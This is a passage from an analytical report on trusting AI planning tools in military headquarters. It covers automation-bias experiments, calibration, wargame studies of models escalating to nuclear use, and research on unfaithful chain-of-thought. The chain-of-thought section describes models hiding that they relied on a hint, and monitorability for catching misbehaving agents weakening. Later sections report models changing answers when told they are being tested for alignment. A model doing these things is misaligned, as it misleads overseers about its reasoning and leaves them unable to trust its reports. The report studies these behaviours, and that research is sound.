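On 1 July, Army strategists on their basic course wrote proposals for how the United States should respond to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the scenario, the students' papers nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan. The facilitator said students had been leaving it out since it became less prominent in the news.

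This looks like an error of omission, but the facilitator's remark suggests that the software did not cause it. Students were already forgetting Taiwan, and the software failed to remind them. They also didn't simply follow its advice, because their final proposal was far less aggressive than its first recommendation. People can reject part of a machine's advice and still overlook something the advice leaves out.

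Wilcox and Metcalf attribute the omission to a general inability of generative AI to reason about situations without precedent. The exercise is poor evidence for that, because a possible crisis over Taiwan is widely discussed and probably appeared many times in GPT-4o's training data. Asking the model directly which regional interests the proposals had missed might have led it to mention Taiwan. One exercise with a 2024 model also can't show what a 2026 model would do.

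Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They do not compare these groups with similar groups working without AI, and they chose two memorable moments instead of counting how often such moments occurred. The Pacific game is still valuable because it involved people training for theatre staffs, whereas most experiments on automation bias use simpler tasks and less experienced people.

### Four outcomes of advice

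To measure automation bias, researchers need a task with a known answer. Horowitz and Kahn used aircraft identification in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024). In 2022, they surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, China and Russia.

Each person learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the wings and tail, then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser gave an opinion after the person answered, and the person could keep or change that answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They did not use a real AI model, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

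Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those with the most experience and knowledge. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. A short introduction to an AI planner might therefore make some officers more willing to accept its mistakes.

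In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They sorted the responses into four outcomes:

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
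| **Advice is wrong** | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

They applied this scheme to the AI's advice in the easier rounds, where people could check the answer against the picture. They also used two methods to measure how often people changed their answers at all, and the two gave different results.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
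| Followed wrong advice, as a share of easier rounds where the AI was wrong, adjusted for differences between people | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change their answer after correct advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed their answer, as a share of all rounds with advice from an AI or a human | 14% | 23% |
| Average rate of changing answers across the experimental conditions | 6.5% | 11.6% |

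The rates of 8.3% and 18.2% measure automation bias best because they are based only on rounds in which people could make that mistake. Kahn and colleagues do not explain why their two sets of figures for changed answers differ so much. In both sets, cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as civilians.

The civilians may have had good reason to take advice, because people who are guessing have little to lose by following it. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, they identified only 52% of the aircraft correctly, about what they would have got by guessing, while the cadets identified 77%. The cadets still followed wrong advice less often after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

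Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI explains the difference, though they say they can't prove it. After accounting for whether a person was a cadet, they found that knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which gives the AI part of their explanation little support. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets took the test three years after the civilians, once language models had become widely used, and the civilians came from nine countries.

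Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they were told the adviser was well tested (8.5%) as when they were told it was still in testing (4.6%). It made little difference whether they thought the advice came from an AI (6.5%) or a human (6.1%). At least among these cadets, following bad advice seems to have depended more on the adviser's reputation than on whether it was a machine. A staff might accept a wrong estimate from a respected colonel as readily as one from a program.

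The experiment tested only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. Participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice, so the experiment could not show whether they would miss something because the machine did not flag it.

### When people reject good advice

In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement. The Patriot battery in Iraq in 2003 made the opposite mistake when it acted on a machine's wrong classification and destroyed friendly aircraft. A rule to distrust the machine would have helped only in the Patriot case.

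Governments have paid more attention to automation bias than to the opposite error of ignoring correct advice. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce the risk of automation bias. A May 2025 draft from United Nations talks on autonomous weapons contains a similar provision. Kahn and colleagues point to research showing that people blame others less for harmful inaction than for harmful action. An officer who follows a program into a minefield looks careless, while colleagues may see ignoring a program's correct warning about the minefield as an honest mistake.

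It is unclear, though, whether the Vincennes crew rejected the identification because it came from a machine. People who expect an attack can dismiss contrary evidence from any source, including a human lookout.

The same problem affects the West Point figures. In 229 of 516 rounds (44.4%), the AI's advice was correct and cadets kept their first answers. The advice was probably correct in only about half of the 516 rounds. If so, cadets kept their answers in nearly nine out of ten rounds with correct advice. Since they had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, many of those answers were probably already right, and the advice simply matched them. The 44.4% figure therefore can't show how often cadets rejected good advice, or establish Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that aversion was more common than automation bias. They do acknowledge that a person may keep an answer out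 of confidence in it instead of distrust of the system.

A planning experiment shows aversion more directly. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues asked 16 people, mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to match missiles on several ships with planned missions. They could do it by hand or let software propose the matches. The software's plans always followed the fixed rules, such as which warhead a mission needed, but usually left room for improvement. Participants had five minutes, and in one of the two sessions, new orders reversed the missions' priorities with 90 seconds left.

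The sudden change doubled the odds that people would use the software, but with so few participants the true increase could be anywhere from slight to more than threefold. Some people refused to use it at all. They disliked relying on an unfamiliar algorithm that the researchers had described as imperfect, and they thought they could do better by hand. The researchers had the impression that these people coped worst with the new orders but did not test this statistically. The person with the best score in the hurried session considered the software good enough, used it after the orders changed, and then changed the assignments of two missiles.

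That person's quick acceptance of the software's output worked because the software reliably followed the fixed rules. If it had assigned the wrong warhead, the same quick acceptance could have been automation bias.

Aversion to machine advice may be especially hard to detect in a headquarters because nobody carries out the rejected plan. If the software suggests using a second port, but the staff ignores it and the convoy arrives at the first port three days late, the staff may never learn that the second port would have saved those days.

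### Does aircraft identification tell us about planning?

Many planning choices have no known right answer, so they don't fit the four categories. In the last of their four problems, Layton and colleagues asked pilots to get past an isolated storm near Dallas. A northern route saved three minutes and about 2% of the fuel, but the storm was drifting towards it. Seventeen pilots went north, ten went south and three kept to the original route, which passed above the storm. The researchers concluded that nobody could say objectively who was right. So a pilot who rejected the computer's northern route neither avoided an error nor showed algorithm aversion. The same is true of a commander who sends several small convoys after the software recommends one large one.

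But a plan also contains many claims that are right or wrong, such as a ship's range, a task in the order or the number of escorts available. The plan that misled the War College team had an error of this kind. The West Point results are a useful warning about such claims, though the rates will probably differ. Officers have more than ten seconds to check a claim, but a draft plan may contain hundreds of entries with no sign of which one is wrong, so checking it is harder than comparing a wing with a picture. The pilots also had more time and information than the cadets, and some still accepted the poor eastern route.

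Researchers can measure a machine's influence even when a problem has no right answer, as they did on the Portland flight. In a similar trial, they could give some theatre staffs a machine's draft, let others start from nothing, and compare which ports they choose. If most of the staffs with a draft chose its port and few of the others did, the software would have influenced a major decision, even if the port was a sound choice. An enemy with similar software might also find those plans easier to predict.

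The pilots are a better guide to planning than the cadets because they were experts making plans with several competing goals. But their program only drew a line on a map and gave little explanation. A language model can generate several paragraphs supporting its choice and respond to objections, which might expose a weak assumption or make it more convincing. In Holbrook's drone experiment, people often gave up correct answers when a machine disagreed. This suggests that even a few words can be persuasive, but the experiment tested snap judgements about photographs.

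All these experiments except the War College exercises tested people working alone. On a staff, a logistics officer may notice the missing escorts that others overlooked, or may keep quiet because the section chief has already approved the draft. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying teams, partly because an organisation can cause errors that look like personal bias. If a headquarters' procedures require officers to rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, even an officer who doubts the advice may follow it.

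## How can a commander tell how far to trust a plan?

What people do with a tool's output can show whether their trust in it is calibrated. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI tools for lawyers, gives two rates to measure for each tool and task: how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

Both rates are necessary because an officer who approves every draft accepts all the correct ones but catches none of the bad ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments, warns that researchers can confuse reliance with appropriate reliance, which is following a machine's advice only when it is right.

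According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers typically test calibration by making a tool more or less trustworthy and measuring how much people rely on it. This requires knowing how trustworthy the tool is. Researchers knew this in the aircraft identification experiments because they controlled which advice was wrong, but usually nobody knows how trustworthy a campaign plan is.

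### Why results teach so little about plans

Headquarters prepare for many crises that never happen, so they never carry out most of their plans. When they do, the result depends on the enemy and on luck as well as on the plan. A convoy with too few escorts may arrive safely because the enemy's submarines happened to be in port, and a well-escorted one may lose a ship to a mine that no survey could have found.

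A single result should change a commander's confidence in a plan only slightly in this invented example. Suppose 90 of every 100 plans are sound, and that sound plans succeed 70% of the time and flawed ones 40% of the time. Then 27 sound plans and six flawed ones will fail. A commander whose operation has just failed should therefore still be 82% sure that the plan was sound (27 out of 33). After a success, the commander's confidence should rise from 90% to only 94%.

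*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) argues that people need feedback to adjust how much they rely on AI. If they keep accepting polished output without comparing it with later evidence, they may become worse at judging it. The paper proposes this theory but does not test it. A military staff whose plans are mostly never carried out gets very little feedback of this kind.

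### Sixty test runs or four plans a year

A navy can test a mine-hunting boat by laying dummy mines and sending the boat down the same lane repeatedly. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if a machine does a job *n* times without failing, we can have 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 60 flawless runs, that limit is 3/60, or 5%.

The rule follows from multiplying probabilities. A boat that fails on 5% of its runs has a 95% chance of completing one run and a 0.95 × 0.95 chance of completing two. By the 59th run, its chance of a perfect record has fallen just below 5%, so 59 runs without a failure are good evidence that the true failure rate is below 5%. At five runs a day, the navy needs 12 days. If the boat fails once, the navy needs about 93 runs in total to support the same claim.

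Suppose a theatre headquarters completes four large plans a year with an AI planner and, unrealistically, carries out all of them. It would need 15 years to carry out 60 plans. After a first year with no failures, it could rule out only a failure rate above 53% with the same confidence. The supplier would also replace the software several times in those 15 years, so the early results would come from a different product.

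The boat's test record has limits too. Sixty successful runs over sand are weak evidence of how it will perform in a muddy harbour, or against a type of mine the navy has never seen. A software update can also make old results out of date.

Some of an AI planner's work repeats. Each exercise produces dozens of estimates of travel times, fuel use and unloading times, which the staff can compare with what happened. The staff could collect 60 such comparisons within months, provided they decided beforehand what counts as a failure, such as an error of more than a day. A good record would justify relying on the planner's estimates of unloading times, but not on its choice between one large convoy and several small ones.

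### How laxer checking can cancel out a better tool

A commander normally sees only the plans that the staff has accepted. The share of those that are flawed depends on the software and on the people who check its work:

P(flawed given accepted) = (1 − v)(1 − d) / [(1 − v)(1 − d) + v(1 − f)]

*v* is the share of the software's plans that are viable, *d* is the share of flawed plans that the staff catches, and *f* is the share of viable plans that the staff wrongly rejects. The formula divides the number of flawed plans that get through by the number of all plans that get through. The figures in the following illustration are invented, and *f* is 5% in both cases.

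| | Weaker tool, careful staff | Better tool, lax staff |
|---|---|---|
| Viable plans (*v*) | 90% | 97% |
| Flawed plans caught (*d*) | 80% | 20% |
| Flawed plans accepted, per 1,000 drafted | 20 | 24 |
| Good plans accepted, per 1,000 drafted | 855 | about 922 |
| Flawed share of accepted plans | 2.3% | 2.5% |

The better tool has the same viability score as the best tool in the Air Force's DASH trial. It produces less than a third as many flawed plans as the other tool, but the commander receives slightly more flawed plans from it.

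The better tool would leave the commander worse off than the weaker one only if checking got much worse. The staff would have to catch fewer than 28% of the better tool's flawed plans. If they still caught 80%, only 0.6% of accepted plans would be flawed.

But the catch rate can fall even if officers work just as hard. A better tool may stop making obvious mistakes, such as wrong unit names, and leave only subtle ones, such as an infrared weapon assigned to a target under cloud. The formula also weights every flaw equally, while a commander cares far more about missing escorts than about an untidy timetable.

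A headquarters can measure its catch rate by planting errors in drafts and counting how many its officers find. Measuring *v* is harder, because someone has to decide which large plans were viable.

If the staff rejects good plans as often as flawed ones, so that *d* equals *f*, the formula reduces to 1 − *v*. The accepted plans are then as likely to be flawed as the plans the software wrote, so the checking achieves nothing. An experiment with everyday tasks came very close to this result.

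### People trusted good and bad plans alike

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people recruited online. An agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model far weaker than current ones, wrote step-by-step plans for six tasks, including booking flights, paying a credit card bill and planning a trip to Japan. It then carried out the plans in a simulation. Three of the plans were sound and three flawed. The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group could edit the plans, another could correct the agent's actions while it carried them out, a third could do both, and the last could do neither.

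Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted one with a lower rating. Depending on the task and the group, 75% to 97% of people judged the sound plans correctly, but only 3% to 27% did so for the flawed ones.

Both results occurred because people trusted nearly every plan. In the two groups that could not edit, people distrusted on average about 13% of the flawed plans and about 13% of the sound ones, which is no better than rejecting plans at random.

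Letting people edit the plans did not improve their calibration. It helped most with the worst plan, which put two currency trades in one step although the agent could perform only one action per step. Nobody got the right result from that plan without editing it, but 10% to 13% did when they could edit. But editing damaged good plans. In a task about setting alarms, 89% to 95% of people who could not edit the plan got the right result, compared with 75% to 82% of those who could. Editing also made the work more mentally demanding and left people less confident in the plans.

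He et al. suspect that the plans misled people because they looked plausible, with a clear structure and most of what the task required. One participant mostly left the plans unchanged because "they looked fine".

The scoring somewhat understates how well people judged the plans. The credit card plan counted as flawed, but the agent achieved the right result 78% of the time when nobody intervened. Most people who trusted that plan were therefore right about what would happen, but the researchers scored them as wrong. The plan for the trip to Japan counted as sound, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that broke the instructions, and only 6% of people who could not intervene got the right result. Correcting the agent as it worked raised that to 22–23%. Even in simple tasks with known answers, the quality of a plan was a poor predictor of its result.

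Officers would probably check a plan more carefully than online workers earning about £8 an hour, and they know ships better than most people know an agent's planning format, but they also have far more to check.

### What a simulation can rule out

When real trials are scarce, a computer can run the convoy plan 3,000 times overnight, but this measures only the plan's failure rate in the simulation. If the convoy arrives safely every time, the rule of three puts that rate below 0.1%. If the simulated ally always opens its port, however, the runs provide no evidence about what would happen if the real ally refused.

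Simulations are better at exposing bad plans than at confirming good ones. If the escorts run out of fuel halfway through a simulated crossing, and the model's ranges and fuel loads are accurate, the staff has found a real fault. If they don't run out, the plan has passed a test of fuel and distance, but its assumptions about the enemy are still untested.

The Air Force wants AI to make its wargames more realistic, with software agents playing both American forces and their opponents. In *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026), Eliahu Niewood, who directs the department's studies and analysis, said that the fog of war, even on the American side, is "not something we really know how to incorporate", and hoped that AI versions of commanders and operators might help. Simulating China is especially difficult because it has not recently fought a major regional war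 that the United States could observe.

AI players in a wargame could also make a weak plan look strong. If the same language model writes the plan and plays the enemy, the enemy may do only what the planner expected. A staff can reduce this risk by having a different model play the enemy, or an imaginative officer who tries to defeat the plan. The staff would still lack a record of how often plans that won the wargame went on to work.

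### Does the machine know when it is guessing?

A planning tool might label a plan "80% likely to succeed". That label is well calibrated if about 80% of the plans that carry it succeed. Suppose a headquarters carries out ten such plans and only six succeed. Even with a perfectly calibrated tool, six or fewer would succeed about 12% of the time, so the staff could not tell whether the tool was overconfident or the result was due to chance.

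Factual questions allow a better test. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures how often a model guesses when it does not know an answer. The rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, rather than declining to answer, among all those it failed to answer correctly. The company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in October, but 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

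Suppose staff officers ask two models for 100 facts about foreign ports, and each model does not know 20 of them. A model that invents an answer 59% of the time when it does not know would invent about 12, while one that does so 4% of the time would invent about one. The officers would be wrong to treat confident answers from the two models as equally good evidence.

A model with a low rate may still know less than another, though. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and Argon 48%. Out of 100 questions, Carbon would also give two or three more wrong answers than Argon. A headquarters that can look up missing facts might prefer Argon, because the staff would know which questions it had left unanswered.

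The test covers facts a model learned in training, but a planning tool can also search databases. That should reduce guessing, though Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) points out that a model needs knowledge to choose what to search for. The test also doesn't measure judgement. A model that declines to guess the depth of a harbour may still greatly overestimate the chance that an ally will let warships use it.

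### Testing an explanation

Suppose the AI planner recommends the eastern port and explains that its cranes can unload tanks quickly. That may be true of the port without being the reason for the recommendation. The staff can test this by telling the planner that the cranes are broken and running it again. If it still recommends the eastern port, with a new justification, the cranes probably did not matter much.

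Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used this kind of test on a large scale. They had an AI agent look for odd behaviour in language models, propose a cause, change the prompt to test it and check whether the behaviour changed. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers a piece of code would produce. The agent proposed that the names "max" and "min" in the code had caused the error. The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with those names, but in only one with the neutral names "a" and "b".

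The 30 responses matter because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. A staff that changed the fact about the cranes and ran the planner only once could mistake random variation for an effect. The staff should also change one fact at a time, or it won't know which change affected the plan.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none helped another AI predict how a change to the prompt would affect the model's behaviour. For now, changing the input and rerunning the planner seems more dependable, and it needs no access to the model's internals.

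This test shows what a recommendation depends on, but the recommendation can still be bad. A planner might switch ports exactly as its explanation implies and still be wrong about the number of cranes at each port.

### Reading the machine's reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps can leave out what decided the answer, so an officer who reads them may wrongly believe they show how the model reached its plan. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a trigonometry problem whose prompt included the hint "the answer is 4". The model produced a calculation that led to 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that reasoning models mentioned such hints less than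 20% of the time when they relied on them.

In a headquarters, the hint might be a commander's remark that the eastern port looks promising. The AI planner could then write three pages of analysis that lead to the eastern port without mentioning the remark. The commander would take the analysis as independent support for the idea, although the planner had only repeated it.

Readers also have trouble telling which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) interrupted models at each step of a mathematics problem and had them finish it 50 times from that point. A step mattered if it raised the share of runs that ended in the model's original answer. In one solution, two steps in which the model checked for its own mistakes looked almost the same, but one made no difference and the other raised the chance of reaching the correct answer from about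 52% to 94%. AI judges that read the text spotted the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of what was possible. The study used small models and had no human readers, so officers reading a plan in their own field might do better.

Sometimes a model keeps writing out its reasoning after it has settled on an answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found this often in nine models with up to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. A long discussion of the western port's disadvantages may therefore have had no influence on the choice.

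Users often can't see a model's full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, OpenAI showed users summaries of its models' reasoning, and some Anthropic models left the reasoning out by default.

The problem will probably get worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes from two indirect measures that written reasoning will become a weaker guide as models grow more capable. The measures are how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute, reported in December 2026 that many of the properties that make AI agents monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected. Both papers are mainly about catching agents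 that misbehave, but a staff that relies on written reasoning to understand a plan faces the same difficulty.

Visible reasoning is still useful as a list of claims to check. If one claim is that the eastern port has three working cranes, an officer can phone the port to confirm it, whether or not the number of cranes affected the recommendation. The reasoning may also include an assumption that the finished plan omits. But an officer shouldn't trust a plan more because its reasoning is long, orderly and easy to follow.

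### What an expert's approval is worth

An experienced logistics officer can spot problems that no simulation includes, such as dockworkers at a port who strike every spring. Expert review is probably the best available check on a plan's facts and feasibility. It is less reliable for predicting whether the plan will succeed, because experts have seen few large plans carried out.

Experts also disagree. The nine officers who graded plans for Kott and colleagues gave widely varying scores. Some of that spread must reflect real differences between the plans, but one officer's approval could still depend as much on the officer as on the plan. Layton and colleagues' airline pilots disagreed in a similar way about the storm near Dallas.

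Several reviewers who write down their views before talking to each other give a commander better evidence than several who agree during the same briefing. It also helps if they report what they checked. A reviewer who phoned the port and learned that only two of its three cranes work gives the commander a reason to change the unloading time. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* lists checking only for plausibility as one way that calibration fails. Hearing that the schedule "looks reasonable" gives the commander almost nothing to go on, because a faulty plan can look reasonable too. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, most participants trusted a currency plan that never worked unless someone edited it.

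## Does an AI adviser bring its own leanings to strategy?

A language model may be biased towards some kinds of option before anyone describes the crisis, so its plan can lean one way even when the facts and arithmetic are correct. Officers have leanings too, but a commander who has worked with a cautious colonel for years can allow for that caution. The commander usually knows much less about the tendencies of a model that its supplier keeps replacing.

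### Where a leaning comes from

A language model learns from human writing, which covers some subjects more than others. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, suggest that scholars of international relations mostly study how conflicts escalate and say less about how they calm down. A model trained on that work may have more to draw on when it proposes a show of force than when it proposes a way to calm a conflict, though they did not test this idea.

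Developers then tune the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers they rated highly. Raters tend to like harmless answers, which could push the model towards restraint. They also tend to like answers that agree with them, which could push it towards whatever the user seems to want, even if that is an attack.

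The staff also brings its own leanings to the advice through the prompt. Mentioning a deadline or telling the model that the leadership expects to win can change the advice even if the facts stay the same.

Peter Layton, an associate fellow of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, argues that AI advisers also favour what can be counted. In RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, he argues that software can model the loss of tanks and ammunition but not the shock that makes an enemy commander give up, so staffs that rely on it may drift towards wearing the enemy down. His example is Lavender, an Israeli system that identified suspected Hamas members. Foot soldiers were easier to find than senior commanders, and they came to dominate the target lists.

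That case concerns targeting, not campaign planning. The argument also applies more to systems that optimise a score, such as COA-GPT's test simulation, than to language models, which readily write about resolve and reputation.

### The first wargames

Rivera and colleagues tested five models in simulations where a single model controlled all eight invented countries. On each of 14 simulated days, the model chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran every combination of model and opening scenario ten times and scored each action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike.

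No model calmed the situation significantly over the 14 days, even when the game began without a conflict. In that neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26, and about 0.2% of its actions were nuclear. GPT-4 and Claude 2 took no nuclear action. For a version of GPT-4 without the usual tuning, about 7% of actions were nuclear, one of them with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it." Tuning evidently made nuclear actions much rarer, but it didn't remove the tendency to escalate.

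No people played the same game, so the experiment can't show whether the models were more warlike than human leaders. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in 21 teams. The teams advised an American president during a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulated whole teams of advisers. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for eight.

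The models were more willing than the experts to escalate on the first move, but there was no clear pattern on the second, so the results don't show that models are simply more aggressive. The models became more aggressive when they had to write out a discussion before deciding, which brought them closer to the human teams.

Two smaller findings matter more for a staff. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when the prompt included the president's priorities, which were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. The simulated advisers also hardly ever disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Asking one of these models to imitate several officers would therefore not have given a staff a range of independent opinions.

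All the models in these two studies are several generations old. They are useful now mainly as a record of what to test for.

### Three models in a nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the crisis, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

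In 95% of the games, at least one side reached or passed the level for tactical nuclear use. Eight of the options were concessions, ranging from minimal to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. The median of its highest escalation in each game rose from 175 to 900, on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. Payne suspects that tuning gave the model a high threshold for escalation, and that the prospect of certain defeat pushed it past that threshold. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

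The rules probably account for some of the aggression. Territory shifted to whichever side chose the more escalatory action, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. A side that conceded therefore lost territory at once, while a real government might get a ceasefire or an ally's support in return. As in Rivera's study, no people played the game for comparison.

GPT-5.2's restraint was also a leaning. Its opponents learned that they could advance without much risk, and an adviser that always recommends waiting could harm a real government in a similar way. All three models now have successors, so these particular habits may already be out of date. The more lasting lesson is probably that the same model can look peaceful in one set of games and reckless in another, as GPT-5.2 did.

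### Advice to named countries

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has worked with Scale AI, which leads Thunderforge, on tests that ask models for recommendations. For the first, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 400 scenarios and swapped the names of the countries involved.

When the only choice was whether to use force, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models recommended it to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended force that often to China, India or Russia. If a similar leaning affected a model's predictions, a staff that used the model to play China as the enemy might face an opponent less willing to use force than the real China.

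GPT-4o was the least escalatory of the seven models, yet students at the Army War College toned down its advice on a Chinese cyberattack. One exercise is weak evidence, but it suggests that a model can be more restrained than other models and still be too aggressive for the officers who use it.

The second test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), put 151 scenarios to eight newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses. In crises, the share of recommendations for a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these were for threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its responses.

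The models' advice varied greatly by country. They recommended a nuclear option 31% of the time to North Korea and about 10% of the time to the United States. The 2025 test seemed to show the reverse, but it covered the use of force in general and used other models and scenarios. Some of the difference between countries may be sensible, because nuclear states have different doctrines. When Jensen and colleagues reviewed a sample of the models' explanations, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

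The answers also changed from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A single run therefore can't show which way a model leans.

### What one sentence can change

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model played a leader deciding whether to start a war and rated its willingness from 0 to 100. The prompt described each of five factors as high or low: the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost.

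The average rating was 20.7. When Chupilkin added one sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating dropped from 26.8 to almost zero.

The extra sentence also changed which factors mattered most. The chance of success had been the most important factor for 17 of the 20 models, but civilian deaths became the most important for 12. This was mainly because success and public support counted for less, as the relative weight on civilian deaths did not clearly rise. Chupilkin doesn't conclude that the models were being deceptive. If a headquarters tells a model that it is being tested for safety, the results may be a poor guide to what the same model will recommend in everyday use.

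The language a model reasons in can change its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, cast nine models as strategic advisers in a game where a nuclear launch guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate. In the version where its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of English runs and none of the Japanese runs.

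In a follow-up, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to reason in. Telling it to reason in English, which seems to have nothing to do with strategy, raised the share of runs in which it recommended a launch from 40% to 93%. When told to reason in Japanese, it recommended a launch in 37% of runs. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing associates nuclear weapons more closely with their victims, but could not inspect the training text to check. Five of the nine models recommended a launch in most runs regardless of the language.

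*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found similar effects when it simulated a dispute between allies over Greenland with eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. All eight escalated more when the prompt primed them to think about coercion, while a prompt that stressed norms strongly reduced escalation.

### Playing a president or advising a staff

Findings from games in which a model plays a president may not apply to staff planning. In such a game, the model has a rival to beat and no colleagues. A staff might ask it for a list of assumptions or three ways to get a convoy across an ocean, and people then decide what to do with the answer.

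GPT-5.2 appears in three of the studies, which allows a rough comparison.

| Study | Role | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touchent | Adviser | Leaders expect to win; the opponent can't retaliate | Recommended a nuclear launch in 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues (2026) | Adviser | Crises facing named nuclear states | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of responses |
| Payne | Leader | No deadline | Reached the level for tactical nuclear use in 17% of games |
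| Payne | Leader | Fixed deadline | Reached that level in every game |

The two advisory results differ more from each other than the two leader results do. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the role, but calling a model an adviser clearly doesn't make its advice moderate. Its goal and the scenario's stated consequences of failure may matter more.

In these tests the model picks one action from a list, which is far from staff work. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes likely strategic uses such as summarising documents and predicting an adversary's moves. A leaning would be harder to notice in that work, and none of these experiments tested for it there. For example, a summary that gives four paragraphs to an adversary's troop movements and one line to its offer of talks may make force look like the natural choice without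 recommending anything.

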